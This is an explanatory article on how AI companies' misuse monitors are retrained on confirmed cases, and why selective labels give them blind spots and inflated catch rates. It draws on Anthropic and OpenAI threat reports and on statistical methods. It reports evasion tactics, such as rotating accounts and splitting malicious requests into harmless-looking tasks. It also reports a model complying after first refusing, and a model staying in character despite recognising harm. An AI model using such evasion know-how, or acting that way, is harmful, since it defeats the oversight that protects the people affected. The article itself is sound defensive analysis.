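# Misuse labels that depend on detection, and the blind spots of retrained AI monitors

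## How confirmed misuse cases are found and used to improve monitors

Misuse monitoring is how AI companies find and stop customers who use their models for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda, weapons design and other prohibited purposes. Employees at companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cannot read every conversation. In one campaign, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Automated systems therefore screen conversations first, and human investigators look closely at a selection of accounts.

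Monitors need regular improvement because people who misuse AI change their methods. Cases that investigators have already confirmed are an obvious source of training data. However, these cases exclude misuse that nobody looked at, so a monitor trained on them may keep missing what it missed before, and a company that tests the monitor on the same cases will not notice.

A *monitor* is an automated system that scores activity for likely misuse. It may be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a probe (which reads the monitored model's internal activations as it runs) or a second language model that reads the conversation. A *flag* is the monitor's signal that someone should examine an account or conversation, or that the system should block it. A *confirmed case* is an account that investigators have examined and judged to be misuse. An *unexamined* account is one that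 nobody has investigated, so its status is unknown. A database that records only bans does not distinguish unexamined accounts from benign ones. The *catch rate* is the share of all real misuse that the monitor flags (technical papers call it recall). A *blind spot* is a kind of misuse that the monitor rarely flags and that investigators therefore rarely confirm.

### The investigation cycle

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, divides their work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case from Bangladesh illustrates all six. During internal investigations, Anthropic found an operation that used Claude to fabricate Bengali-language news in favour of the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since 2024 (detect). Investigators learned that a custom program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three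 full stories and 15 image prompts, and that the operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection (investigate). They traced the activity to one person in Gaibandha District and found no proof that the party directed or paid for it (attribute). Anthropic banned the accounts (disrupt). It expected the operator to return under new names, so it built detections around the operation's behavioural signature (strengthen), and it passed indicators to the platforms that had carried the videos (share).

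Every later step depends on who is identified in the first. Anthropic says its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. It gives no figures for how much each contributes.

The fifth step turns the sequence into a loop. In its chapter on influence operations, Anthropic writes that it feeds the findings of each investigation, including new tactics, back into its detection systems. Its chapter on weapons mentions a new set of classifiers for traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development. A detection built on one operator's signature will mostly catch that operator again, whereas a new classifier can also catch other people who behave in similar ways. *Repeated retraining* means training a new monitor on the data gathered under the last one, deploying it, and later doing the same again. It is hard to tell from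 Anthropic's public writing how literally it does this, because "findings" could mean labelled examples for a classifier or a rule that an engineer writes by hand after reading the case file.

Anyone who turns bans into training labels has to check what each ban was for. In the weapons chapter, Anthropic describes a Russia-based group that was building software for an attack-drone swarm. Eight of the group's nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work, but Anthropic's policy in such cases was to ban every account it could link to the actor. In two biology cases, both about toxins, Anthropic says it banned the researchers for evading its regional restrictions, and it says explicitly that it does not assert any intent to harm. A data set that labeled all of these cases simply as "misuse" would include conversations with nothing useful for training a weapons or biology monitor.

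### How the published cases began

The companies' published case studies can be used to test the common assumption that most investigations start because an existing monitor or an outside tip pointed to the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report and three OpenAI publications describe cases one by one. The OpenAI publications are *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The table sorts the cases by what the company wrote about how each investigation started. An *external referral* is a report of misuse from outside the company's own monitors.

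| Publication | Cases | Monitor or "internal detections" | External referral | "Internal" or "ongoing" investigations | No origin given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 29 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 43 |

The counts follow the publications' headings, except that operations described separately under a shared heading are counted separately. The October 2025 row leaves out an influence operation called "Nine—emdash Line" and counts OpenAI's chapters on scams and on Chinese government users as one case each, though each chapter covers several sets of accounts.

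For 43 of the 58 cases, about three quarters, the companies don't explain what led them to investigate. Only six cases clearly began with a monitor or a tip. Anthropic credits "internal detections" for finding a Malaysian election-manipulation platform and four accounts that wrote copy for Russian state media, and a blocked request for a biology case discussed again below. The tips came from a group of researchers who track the Wagner mercenary company, from OpenAI (to Anthropic) and from Meta (to OpenAI).

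The nine cases that Anthropic attributes to investigations are less informative than they look, because an internal investigation into suspected weapons development must have started from something, perhaps a flag, a keyword search or a lead from an older case. One of the nine involved a Chinese-language suite for electronic warfare whose default scenario contained targets in Taiwan. Anthropic mentions that content flagged by its safeguards helped tie the user to Chinese research institutions, so monitor output contributed to that case, though it may not have supplied the first lead.

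The origins seem to be missing because of editing more than secrecy about particular cases. Anthropic's report states an origin for all nine influence operations, because Anthropic promised one in the introduction to that chapter. It gives none for the five cyber cases, the ten surveillance cases or the seven cases of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). OpenAI leaves similar gaps but gives some hints. One of its October 2025 cases concerns an operation that it had exposed a year earlier. In another chapter, OpenAI mentions that scammers had texted one of its investigators, but doesn't say that the text opened the case. Two of the cyber cases overlap with reports by outside security firms, but it is unclear whether those reports led OpenAI to the accounts or confirmed what it already had.

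The claim that most cases start from monitors or tips is therefore plausible but unproven. It fits the general description of the four sources of leads, and neither company attributes any of the 58 cases to a random check of unflagged accounts. But the case studies could not show whether the claim is true even if every one had a stated origin, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found and says they are not typical misuse.

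One search in the Anthropic report differed in selecting activity by who the users appeared to be. Investigators searched 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. This kind of search can find conversations that a content monitor hadn't flagged, but it will miss any user whose affiliation is well hidden.

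### Links between accounts

After finding one account, investigators look for others that share its servers, payment details or habits, and the number of confirmed accounts can grow very fast. Anthropic banned a China-based operation that monitored dissidents, then banned a second group of accounts that used the same infrastructure, and was still mapping a wider network when it published. In the biology case, one blocked request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. The Alibaba campaign used two pools of fraudulent accounts, the first of which held nearly 5,000.

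Following links between accounts is good practice. It raises the *examination probability* of neighbouring accounts, which is the chance that someone investigates them by any route. Some of these accounts will have scored low on every monitor. Those confirmed as misuse give the training data examples of behaviour that the monitors missed, which flags cannot provide.

When investigators find a cluster of accounts by following links from one account, the discovery of the whole cluster depends on how that first account was found. If a monitor flagged it, every linked account entered the record because of that flag, including accounts that no monitor ever scored highly. Investigators can't reach an operation this way if all of its accounts escape notice. So 5,000 accounts found through one lead provide about as much evidence about how misuse is discovered as one account does. To measure how far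 a set of confirmed cases depends on the old monitor, researchers should record, for each account, how the first account in its chain was discovered. The number of accounts that investigators later reached by hand is a poor substitute.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The fullest public example of confirmed cases feeding into better monitors is a study of hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account could be included only if automated safeguards or the threat intelligence team detected it, and Anthropic then concluded that it had broken the rules on cyber activity and banned it. There also had to be enough detail on file to sort its behaviour into MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Many banned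 accounts may have lacked that detail, and the study describes the 832 as "just a subset".

For each account, the team summarized the observed activity, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the actor appeared, how much the model had contributed to the harm the actor sought, and how much damage had followed or could follow. They added the components rather than multiplying them so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victim yet would still register. The score draws on the output of Anthropic's own safety classifiers, as well as open-source and internal intelligence.

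The accounts with the highest scores tended to use Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Only 54 of the 832 accounts involved lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues report that, in response to the results, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to the high-risk behaviours identified in the analysis.

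This process is circular because classifier output contributes to an account's score, the scores mark certain techniques as dangerous, and Anthropic then adjusts the classifiers to catch those techniques. This helps with behaviour that the classifiers already recognise. Behaviour that they recognise badly will appear in fewer accounts, possibly with lower scores, and so is less likely to be prioritised in the next round of improvements. The strength of this effect depends on how much weight the classifiers carry in the score. Guru and colleagues tested for another kind of circularity by removing the technical-sophistication component from the score, and found that the ranking of accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). That result is reassuring about the score's components, but recalculating scores for the 832 accounts cannot add the accounts that Anthropic never caught.

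The same uncertainty applies to activities the study rarely found. Attacks on Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing users and machines on a company network), tampering with cloud infrastructure and escapes from software containers are common in real intrusions but were rare in the data. Late-stage activity in general was much rarer than preparation, so Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models mainly in the early stages. They may well be right, but the data would look the same if monitors seldom flagged late-stage requests, perhaps because many of them read like routine system administration.

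In the study, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues caution that improved threat detection may have contributed. The ratio of these accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1.3. If the real mix of attackers stayed constant and detection explained the entire rise, a higher-risk account's chance of entering the data, relative to a low-risk account's, must have grown about two and a half times. That is a large change for half a year, but conceivable while a company is improving its detectors.

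Guru and colleagues also cite changes in technique as evidence of a real shift. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the users of a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the building of malware and other tools fell by 12%. But these numbers come from the same 832 accounts, and they would move in the same direction if the monitors had become better at spotting activity inside networks. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which slightly strengthens the case for a real shift because it suggests that investigators were not just writing fuller summaries. Some of the rise is probably real, but the study does not show how much.

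### Two places where labels go missing

Labels can be missing because nobody looked at an account or because a block ended the activity early, and these two causes need separate treatment.

Investigators normally never see activity that no monitor flags and no outsider reports. In one of Anthropic's Iranian cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the user broke the work into small web-development tasks, each harmless by itself. Anthropic knows this because it caught the user. A more careful user who never sent the openly malicious requests might have gone unexamined. If a training set counts unexamined accounts as benign, the next monitor trained on it would learn to treat this pattern of work as benign. Sometimes investigators can't examine the activity later either. In the biology case, the platform ran its customers' traffic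 through a service that retains no data, so there was little content to go back to.

When a monitor blocks a request, the company has a record of it but doesn't know what the user would have done with an answer. In May 2026, a biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic still opened an investigation because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and so found the platform and its researchers. The operator returned within days of the bans, and later material suggested that the research had gone beyond a proposal. Anthropic thus learned who was asking and some of what they did next, but not what Claude's help would have added.

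A model's refusal can also end the record of a case, because the company rarely learns what the user did next. OpenAI describes an exception. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had gone elsewhere for the editing, the record would have ended with the refusal.

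Often the only label on a blocked request is the monitor's own verdict. If engineers record the request as misuse without checking it, they train the new monitor to agree with the old one, and a legitimate scientist blocked by mistake gets the same label as a real offender. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* when true outcomes are known only for the cases selected for examination by an earlier decision. Blocking adds a further problem, because even careful reviewers cannot observe what would have happened without the block.

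### Labels for the model in the conversation

Confirmed cases can also be used to train the large model itself to recognise misuse in its own conversations, though little about this is publicly documented. Anthropic describes a set of accounts connected with Chinese police and state security. In one case Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions. The company writes that it is incorporating these findings into new safeguards and "into our model training". OpenAI similarly says that its safety teams use information from disrupted operations to improve "model behavior", among other things. These statements show that investigations influence training, but neither company says in them whether an investigator's verdict becomes a label on particular conversations, or whether it measures how well the model then judges its own exchanges.

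Confirmed misuse cases are hard to use directly as training examples because investigators judge an account or a whole network, while the model sees one conversation at a time. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked with at least 25,000 real ones. The instructions to the model read like those of any companion app, and neither the deception nor the way the operators made money was visible within any single conversation. In a small number of sampled conversations, the model's reasoning identified the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but the model stayed in character. Those conversations are useful training examples because the evidence was present and the model failed to act on it. The rest are less clearly useful, since applying the network's verdict to all of them would push the model to treat ordinary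 role-play as fraud. To avoid that, investigators would have to mark which conversations contained evidence the model could have used, in addition to deciding that the account deserved a ban.

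## Why catch rates measured on confirmed cases are too high

Confirmed cases are also an obvious way to check how well a monitor works. Engineers can calculate the share of them that the monitor had flagged and report it as the catch rate. This figure is usually too high, often by a wide margin, because investigators looked at most of the accounts involved only after the monitor had flagged them.

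### An invented example

In an invented example, a company has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them misuse its model, 600 in a familiar way and 400 in an unfamiliar way. The monitor flags 80% of the familiar kind and 5% of the unfamiliar kind, or 500 accounts in total, along with 1,500 innocent ones. Outsiders report 5% of each kind, or 50 accounts, but the monitor has already flagged half of those, so the reports add only 25. Investigators examine every flagged or reported account and always judge it correctly.

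| | Familiar misuse | Unfamiliar misuse | All misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number of accounts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed after a flag | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Confirmed after a referral only | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Never examined | 114 | 361 | 475 |
| Catch rate measured on confirmed cases | 99% | 51% | 95% |
| True catch rate | 80% | 5% | 50% |

The company has 525 confirmed cases, and the monitor flagged 500 of them, so the measured catch rate is 95%, while the true rate is 50%. The unfamiliar kind makes up 40% of real misuse but only 7% of the confirmed cases (39 of 525). Breaking the figures down by kind doesn't correct the error, since the monitor appears to catch about half of the unfamiliar misuse when it really catches a twentieth. Anyone reading the company's records would conclude that the unfamiliar kind is rare and that the monitor works fairly well on it.

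The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *c* be the true catch rate and *r* the share of missed misuse that comes to light by some other route. If investigators examine everything the monitor flags, then

measured catch rate = *c* / (*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)).

With *r* at 5%, as in the example, a monitor that catches 90% of misuse gets a measured catch rate of 99%. One that catches 50% gets 95%, and one that catches 10% still gets 69%. A monitor could therefore go from missing one case in ten to missing half, and its measured catch rate would fall by only about four points. If the monitor is the only route to confirmation, the measured catch rate is 100% however bad the monitor is. The figure could also be too low, if investigators had such a backlog that they reached flagged misuse less often than unflagged misuse, but that seems unlikely.

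Investigators examined every flagged account, so the company can trust that 500 of the 2,000, or 25%, were misuse. A team may therefore have good evidence about its false alarms but almost none about the misuse it misses.

### Bail hearings and biopsies

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use bail to illustrate the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges do not release people at random. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such selectively labeled cases estimates the probability of an outcome given that a human had already made a particular prediction about the case. Similarly, a monitor trained on examined accounts estimates the chance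 of misuse only among accounts that somebody thought worth examining.

Verification bias, an older version of this problem in medicine, is the closer match for misuse monitoring. The definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients who have tested positive on a cheaper one. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy when a blood marker exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. A researcher who evaluates the blood test on the men who had biopsies is using cases that the test helped select. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem for AI systems generally, where evaluators rely on data gathered under the decision system they hope to improve.

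Some medical data sets record every untested patient as healthy to avoid gaps. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain that a model trained on such records will underestimate risk in groups that doctors test too rarely. Counting unexamined accounts as benign causes the same problem in a monitor. In the invented example, this counting would mislabel 361 of the 400 accounts engaged in the unfamiliar kind of misuse, but the measured catch rate would stay at 95% because it includes only accounts labelled as misuse.

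### What a correction requires

Whether statistical methods can correct the catch rate depends on why investigators examined some accounts and not others. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), a review of the methods used in medicine, distinguishes three situations.

When investigators choose accounts at random, the accounts they examine resemble the rest, so the catch rate measured on them differs from the true rate only by chance.

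Sometimes investigators choose which accounts to examine using only features the company records for every account, such as the monitor's flag or the account's age. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a misleading name. The raw catch rate is wrong in this case, but it can be corrected, because examined accounts can stand in for unexamined ones with the same recorded features.

Whether an account is examined may depend on something unrecorded, such as a phone call from a victim or an investigator recognising a phrase from an old case. If that factor is also related to misuse, examined accounts differ from unexamined ones with identical records, and reweighting the recorded data cannot remove the difference.

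Collecting more of the same labels doesn't help with that last problem. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that as the sample grows, the error rate on labelled cases approaches the error rate among the kind of cases that get labelled, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population. They call the unrecorded case "notoriously difficult" and say that it typically needs additional information. They get this information from disagreement between decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges who are assigned defendants at random. A company could use differences between its investigators in a similar way, but only for accounts that reach an investigator.

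Correction also requires that every sort of account have some chance of being examined. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels often break this condition, even when every factor behind the selection is recorded. They note that in New Hampshire a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so bail records may contain no outcomes for such people. Similarly, a company that examines only flagged accounts has no information about the rest, even if it knows exactly how it chose which ones to flag.

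### The Begg and Greenes correction, step by step

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that examination depends only on the test result. Alonzo illustrates the bias with 1,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 100 are ill. The test detects 80 of the 100, so its true catch rate (medical papers call it sensitivity) is 80%. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone who tests positive and to a tenth of those who test negative, and they see this:

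| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and ill | 80 | 2 |
| Examined and healthy | 90 | 81 |
| Not examined | 0 | 747 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

Counting only the examined patients, the test detected 80 of 82 ill people, or 98%. The correction goes as follows.

1. Among examined patients with a positive test, 80 of 170 are ill. Applied to all 170 positives, that gives 80 ill people.
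2. Among examined patients with a negative test, 2 of 83 are ill, or 2.4%.
3. Applied to all 830 negatives, that rate gives 20 ill people.
4. The estimated number of ill people is 80 + 20 = 100, so the corrected catch rate is 80 / 100 = 80%.

The result depends on the third step, which treats 83 patients as representative of 830. That is reasonable if the doctors considered only the negative result when choosing those 83.

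In practice, doctors often choose differently. Alonzo applies the method to a 2005 study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Doctors followed up 50 of the 80 positives with angiography, which shows the coronary arteries directly, but only 28 of the 407 negatives. The correction lowered the catch rate from 74.1% to 24.0%, which is probably too far. Fifteen of the 28 negatives had diseased arteries, and the correction assumes that more than half of the other 379 did too. It seems more likely that doctors sent those 28 for angiography because something else about them was worrying.

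When nobody can confirm the assumption, researchers can still work out which catch rates are possible. Alonzo describes a method that calculates the catch rate for every possible number of ill people among the unexamined. For the chest-pain study, the results range from about 10% to 83%. In the invented monitoring example, investigators examine every flag, so the 95% the company measured is the maximum. It is correct only if none of the unexamined accounts is misuse, and the company could honestly report it as "at most 95%".

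### When no unflagged account was examined at random

If investigators have examined no unflagged accounts, the second step of the correction becomes zero divided by zero, and the method can't be used. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeats the advice to give the definitive test to a random share of the people who screen negative. In the paper's own prostate-cancer study, 221 men were negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, which he was given because a computer reading of his scan had picked out a lesion. From that single result, the formula can only estimate that all of the other 220 men have cancer or that none of them do.

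External referrals are no substitute for examining a random share of unflagged accounts. In the invented example, the only unflagged accounts that investigators examined are the 25 that outsiders reported, and all 25 were misuse. Applying the correction to them gives an estimate that all 998,000 unflagged accounts are misuse and that the monitor catches 0.05% of misuse. Even if outsiders had also reported 75 innocent accounts by mistake, the estimate would be about 250,000 misuse accounts. These estimates are unreliable because the correction requires that the choice of accounts to examine not depend on misuse, and outsiders reported these accounts because of the misuse. Referrals can still help to estimate the total if analysts treat them as a second, separate list of cases.

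Examining some unflagged accounts and finding no misuse can also make the catch rate look too high. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a screening programme with 500 patients in which 40 of the 400 negatives have a biopsy. The corrected catch rate is 57% if five of the 40 have cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also found a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% after finding no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered that rate to 70%.

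Misuse is much rarer than disease in these studies, so the instability is worse. In the invented example, only about one unflagged account in 2,000 is misuse. A random check of 10,000 unflagged accounts, five times the number of flags, would find five cases on average, and finding five would give the true catch rate of 50% after correction. But the check could easily find two cases by chance, which would give 71%, or eight, which would give 39%.

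### A heart-attack model that ranked untested patients backwards

Besides making a monitor look better than it is, selective labels can lead a model trained on them to give higher scores to people at lower risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition only by catheterisation, an invasive test.

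Schubert and colleagues used emergency-department records from one American hospital, with 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 on catheterised patients. The untested patients' true diagnoses were unknown, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

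Their explanation is that some forms of the syndrome hardly show on an ECG. Doctors catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else alarms them, such as severe symptoms or a blood marker, neither of which is in the model's input. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG therefore goes with illness more often than it should, and the model learns this connection even though it doesn't hold for everyone else.

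This account fits the results of models trained on separate forms of the disease at a hospital in Chongqing, where all 18,909 patients had angiography. On the untested American patients, the model for complete blockage of an artery, which tends to leave traces on the ECG, scored 0.709, while the model for unstable angina, which may leave none, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

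Some of the reversal may come from the change of outcome. The unstable-angina model also did worse than guessing (0.402) when Schubert and colleagues used it to predict cardiac events in *catheterised* patients, and events within 30 days are an imperfect stand-in for a missed diagnosis. But the mechanism also appears in their simulation, where the true outcomes are known. A model trained on the tested cases scored 0.378 on the untested ones. Reweighting the cases by every factor available to the model did not change the score. Including the unrecorded factor in the reweighting raised it to 0.638, but a real hospital could not do this without recording that factor.

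The invented monitoring example shows the same reversal. Among the accounts that investigators examined, all 25 unflagged ones involved misuse, compared with a quarter of the flagged ones. In the whole population, however, a flagged account is about 500 times as likely to involve misuse as an unflagged one. A new monitor trained only on examined accounts could therefore learn to treat innocent-looking activity as suspicious. The contrast among examined accounts would be weaker if some referrals were mistaken, and no AI company has published evidence of a monitor that learned this reversed pattern. The risk is greatest when the proof of misuse lies outside the conversations, as it did for the companion-app network that Anthropic described.

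### Why a held-out test set doesn't reveal the error

Engineers usually avoid overrating a model by setting aside part of the labelled data, training on the rest and testing on the part the model hasn't seen. This can show that a monitor has memorised its training cases, but not that kinds of misuse are missing from the data, because investigators found the held-out accounts through the same flags and referrals as the others. A random fifth of the 525 confirmed cases is 105 accounts. The old monitor will have flagged about 100 of them, and only about eight will be of the unfamiliar kind. The measured catch rate is again 95%, and a larger test set would only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

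The held-out set can also make the worse monitor look better. Suppose the company is choosing between two replacements. Monitor A catches 95% of familiar misuse and none of the unfamiliar kind. Monitor B catches 80% of familiar misuse and 60% of the unfamiliar kind. If each does equally well on confirmed and unconfirmed accounts of the same kind, A will catch about 88% of the held-out cases and B about 79%, so the company will probably deploy A. But across all 1,000 accounts that misuse the model, A catches 570 and B catches 720.

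## What a monitor learns when it is retrained round after round

Suppose the company deploys Monitor A, which catches 95% of familiar misuse and none of the unfamiliar kind. Over the following year, the company will confirm cases of unfamiliar misuse only where outsiders report them, and engineers will train the next monitor on that year's confirmed cases. That monitor's flags will determine much of the training data for the one after it. *Performative prediction*, the theory of models whose deployment changes their later training data, addresses whether such a sequence improves, stabilizes or gets worse.

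### Stable models and good models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest when it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the source of its data, so it does not cover this case. The paper instead assigns each possible model an *induced distribution*, the mix of cases and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. In each round of retraining, engineers pick the model that best fits the data the previous model induced.

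A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. An *optimal* model is one that has the smallest error on the data that its own predictions help produce. The two can differ, as a coin-tossing example from the paper shows. Before each toss, the coin shows a mark of +1 or −1. The model predicts a chance of heads of 0.5 + *θ* after a +1 and 0.5 − *θ* after a −1. The true chance is 0.5 + *μ* + *εθ* after a +1 and 0.5 − *μ* − *εθ* after a −1. Here *μ* is the real effect of the mark, and *ε* measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true chance.

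If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, a model that starts at *θ* = 0 moves to 0.2 after one round of retraining, then to 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The optimal value is 0.33, because a higher *θ* makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining on data collected at 0.25 doesn't reveal this, since 0.25 fits those data best. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model, even when a better model exists.

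The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable point. It involves three quantities. *Sensitivity* (*ε*) is how far the induced data move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. *Smoothness* (*β*) is how much the correction that a training example demands can change when the example itself changes a little. *Convexity* (*γ*) is how sharply the training error curves upwards on either side of the best model, and a sharper curve holds the best model more firmly in place when the data shift. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

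sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most that ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on these outcomes makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. When the conditions do hold, another theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models in proportion to the sensitivity. If the model hardly changes the data, a stable model is therefore nearly as good as the best one.

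Sudden jumps like the one in this example are common wherever people act on a cut-off, as investigators do when they examine every account above a certain score. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a company can still get close to stability if it picks at random among the successive models produced by a suitable learning algorithm, instead of keeping the latest one. This mixture is close to stable however the population reacts, and it gets closer with more rounds. The result is good evidence that retraining need not swing wildly from one model to another, but it doesn't show that the mixture is accurate, because stability only requires the mixture to fit the data collected while it is in use as well as any single model would.

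These theorems allow the model to change the data in many ways, but they assume that the company then sees the outcome of every case it draws from those data, and a misuse team can't assume that.

### The two-point counterexample

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop the assumption that the company learns every outcome. The company still sees the features of every case, but it learns the outcome only if the model's score reaches a threshold. They prove that one round of retraining on the visible outcomes can produce a model as far from the correct update as the range of possible models allows. Their proof uses a small example in which nobody reacts to the model.

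The example has two kinds of case, which make up 90% and 10% of the population. Every case is positive, which in monitoring terms means misuse. The model has a single parameter *θ*, between 0 and an upper limit *B*. It gives the rare kind a score of *θ* and the common kind a score of −*θ*, and a standard curve turns these scores into probabilities. Raising the probability for one kind lowers it for the other by the same amount, so the model can't rate both kinds as likely misuse.

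With every label visible, the best choice is *θ* = 0, which gives both kinds a probability of 50%. Increasing *θ* would improve the predictions for a tenth of the cases and worsen them for the rest.

Suppose the company sees labels only for cases that score at least 0, and has deployed a model with *θ* slightly above 0. The common kind scores below 0, so all the visible cases are of the rare kind, and all of them are misuse. A higher *θ* always fits these cases better, so retraining raises it to the limit *B*. If *B* is 5, the new model gives the rare kind a 99.3% probability of misuse and the common kind 0.7%. Its average error on the visible labels (measured by log loss, the usual training objective) is 0.007, which looks nearly perfect. Its average error across all cases is 4.5, compared with 0.69 for a model with *θ* at 0. The next round produces the same visible cases and the same model,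 so this is a stable point.

Valdrighi and colleagues designed their example as a worst case, and a real monitor would not fail in this particular way. With one more parameter, the model could correctly rate everything as misuse. Even the "correct" model at 0 is useless for choosing which accounts to examine. A more flexible monitor has a different problem, which is that the visible labels do not determine its score for the common kind. That score could be right or wrong and fit the data equally well. The result is best read as showing that once a threshold hides the labels, no general guarantee is possible without extra information. The paper's remedy, a more cautious form of retraining, uses such information and is covered with the other corrections in the next section.

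### A monitor that counts unexamined accounts as benign

A more hopeful theory comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

new prediction = stable signal + feedback coefficient × old prediction.

Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose people would watch a video for two minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds half a minute. If the platform starts with a prediction of ten minutes, retraining changes it to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and it eventually settles at 4, so the bad starting guess has no lasting effect. Hardt proves that retraining can recover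 the stable signal even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal, if engineers penalise large predictions. In that case, retraining recovers the ranking of the videos, but the predicted times may be wrong.

The theory allows a deployed model to make some kinds of case rarer in the data and others more common, but it requires every kind to stay observable. A monitor can easily break this requirement, and how it does so depends on what engineers do with unexamined accounts.

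Hardt does not discuss misuse monitors, so the following example is invented. Consider all accounts that show a certain pattern of behaviour. Let *m* be the share of them that are actually misuse, and let *r* be the chance that misuse comes to light without the monitor, for instance through an external referral. Investigators examine each remaining account with a probability equal to its score from the current monitor. Engineers label confirmed cases as misuse and everything else, including unexamined accounts, as benign. The new monitor then learns the exact share of these accounts labelled as misuse.

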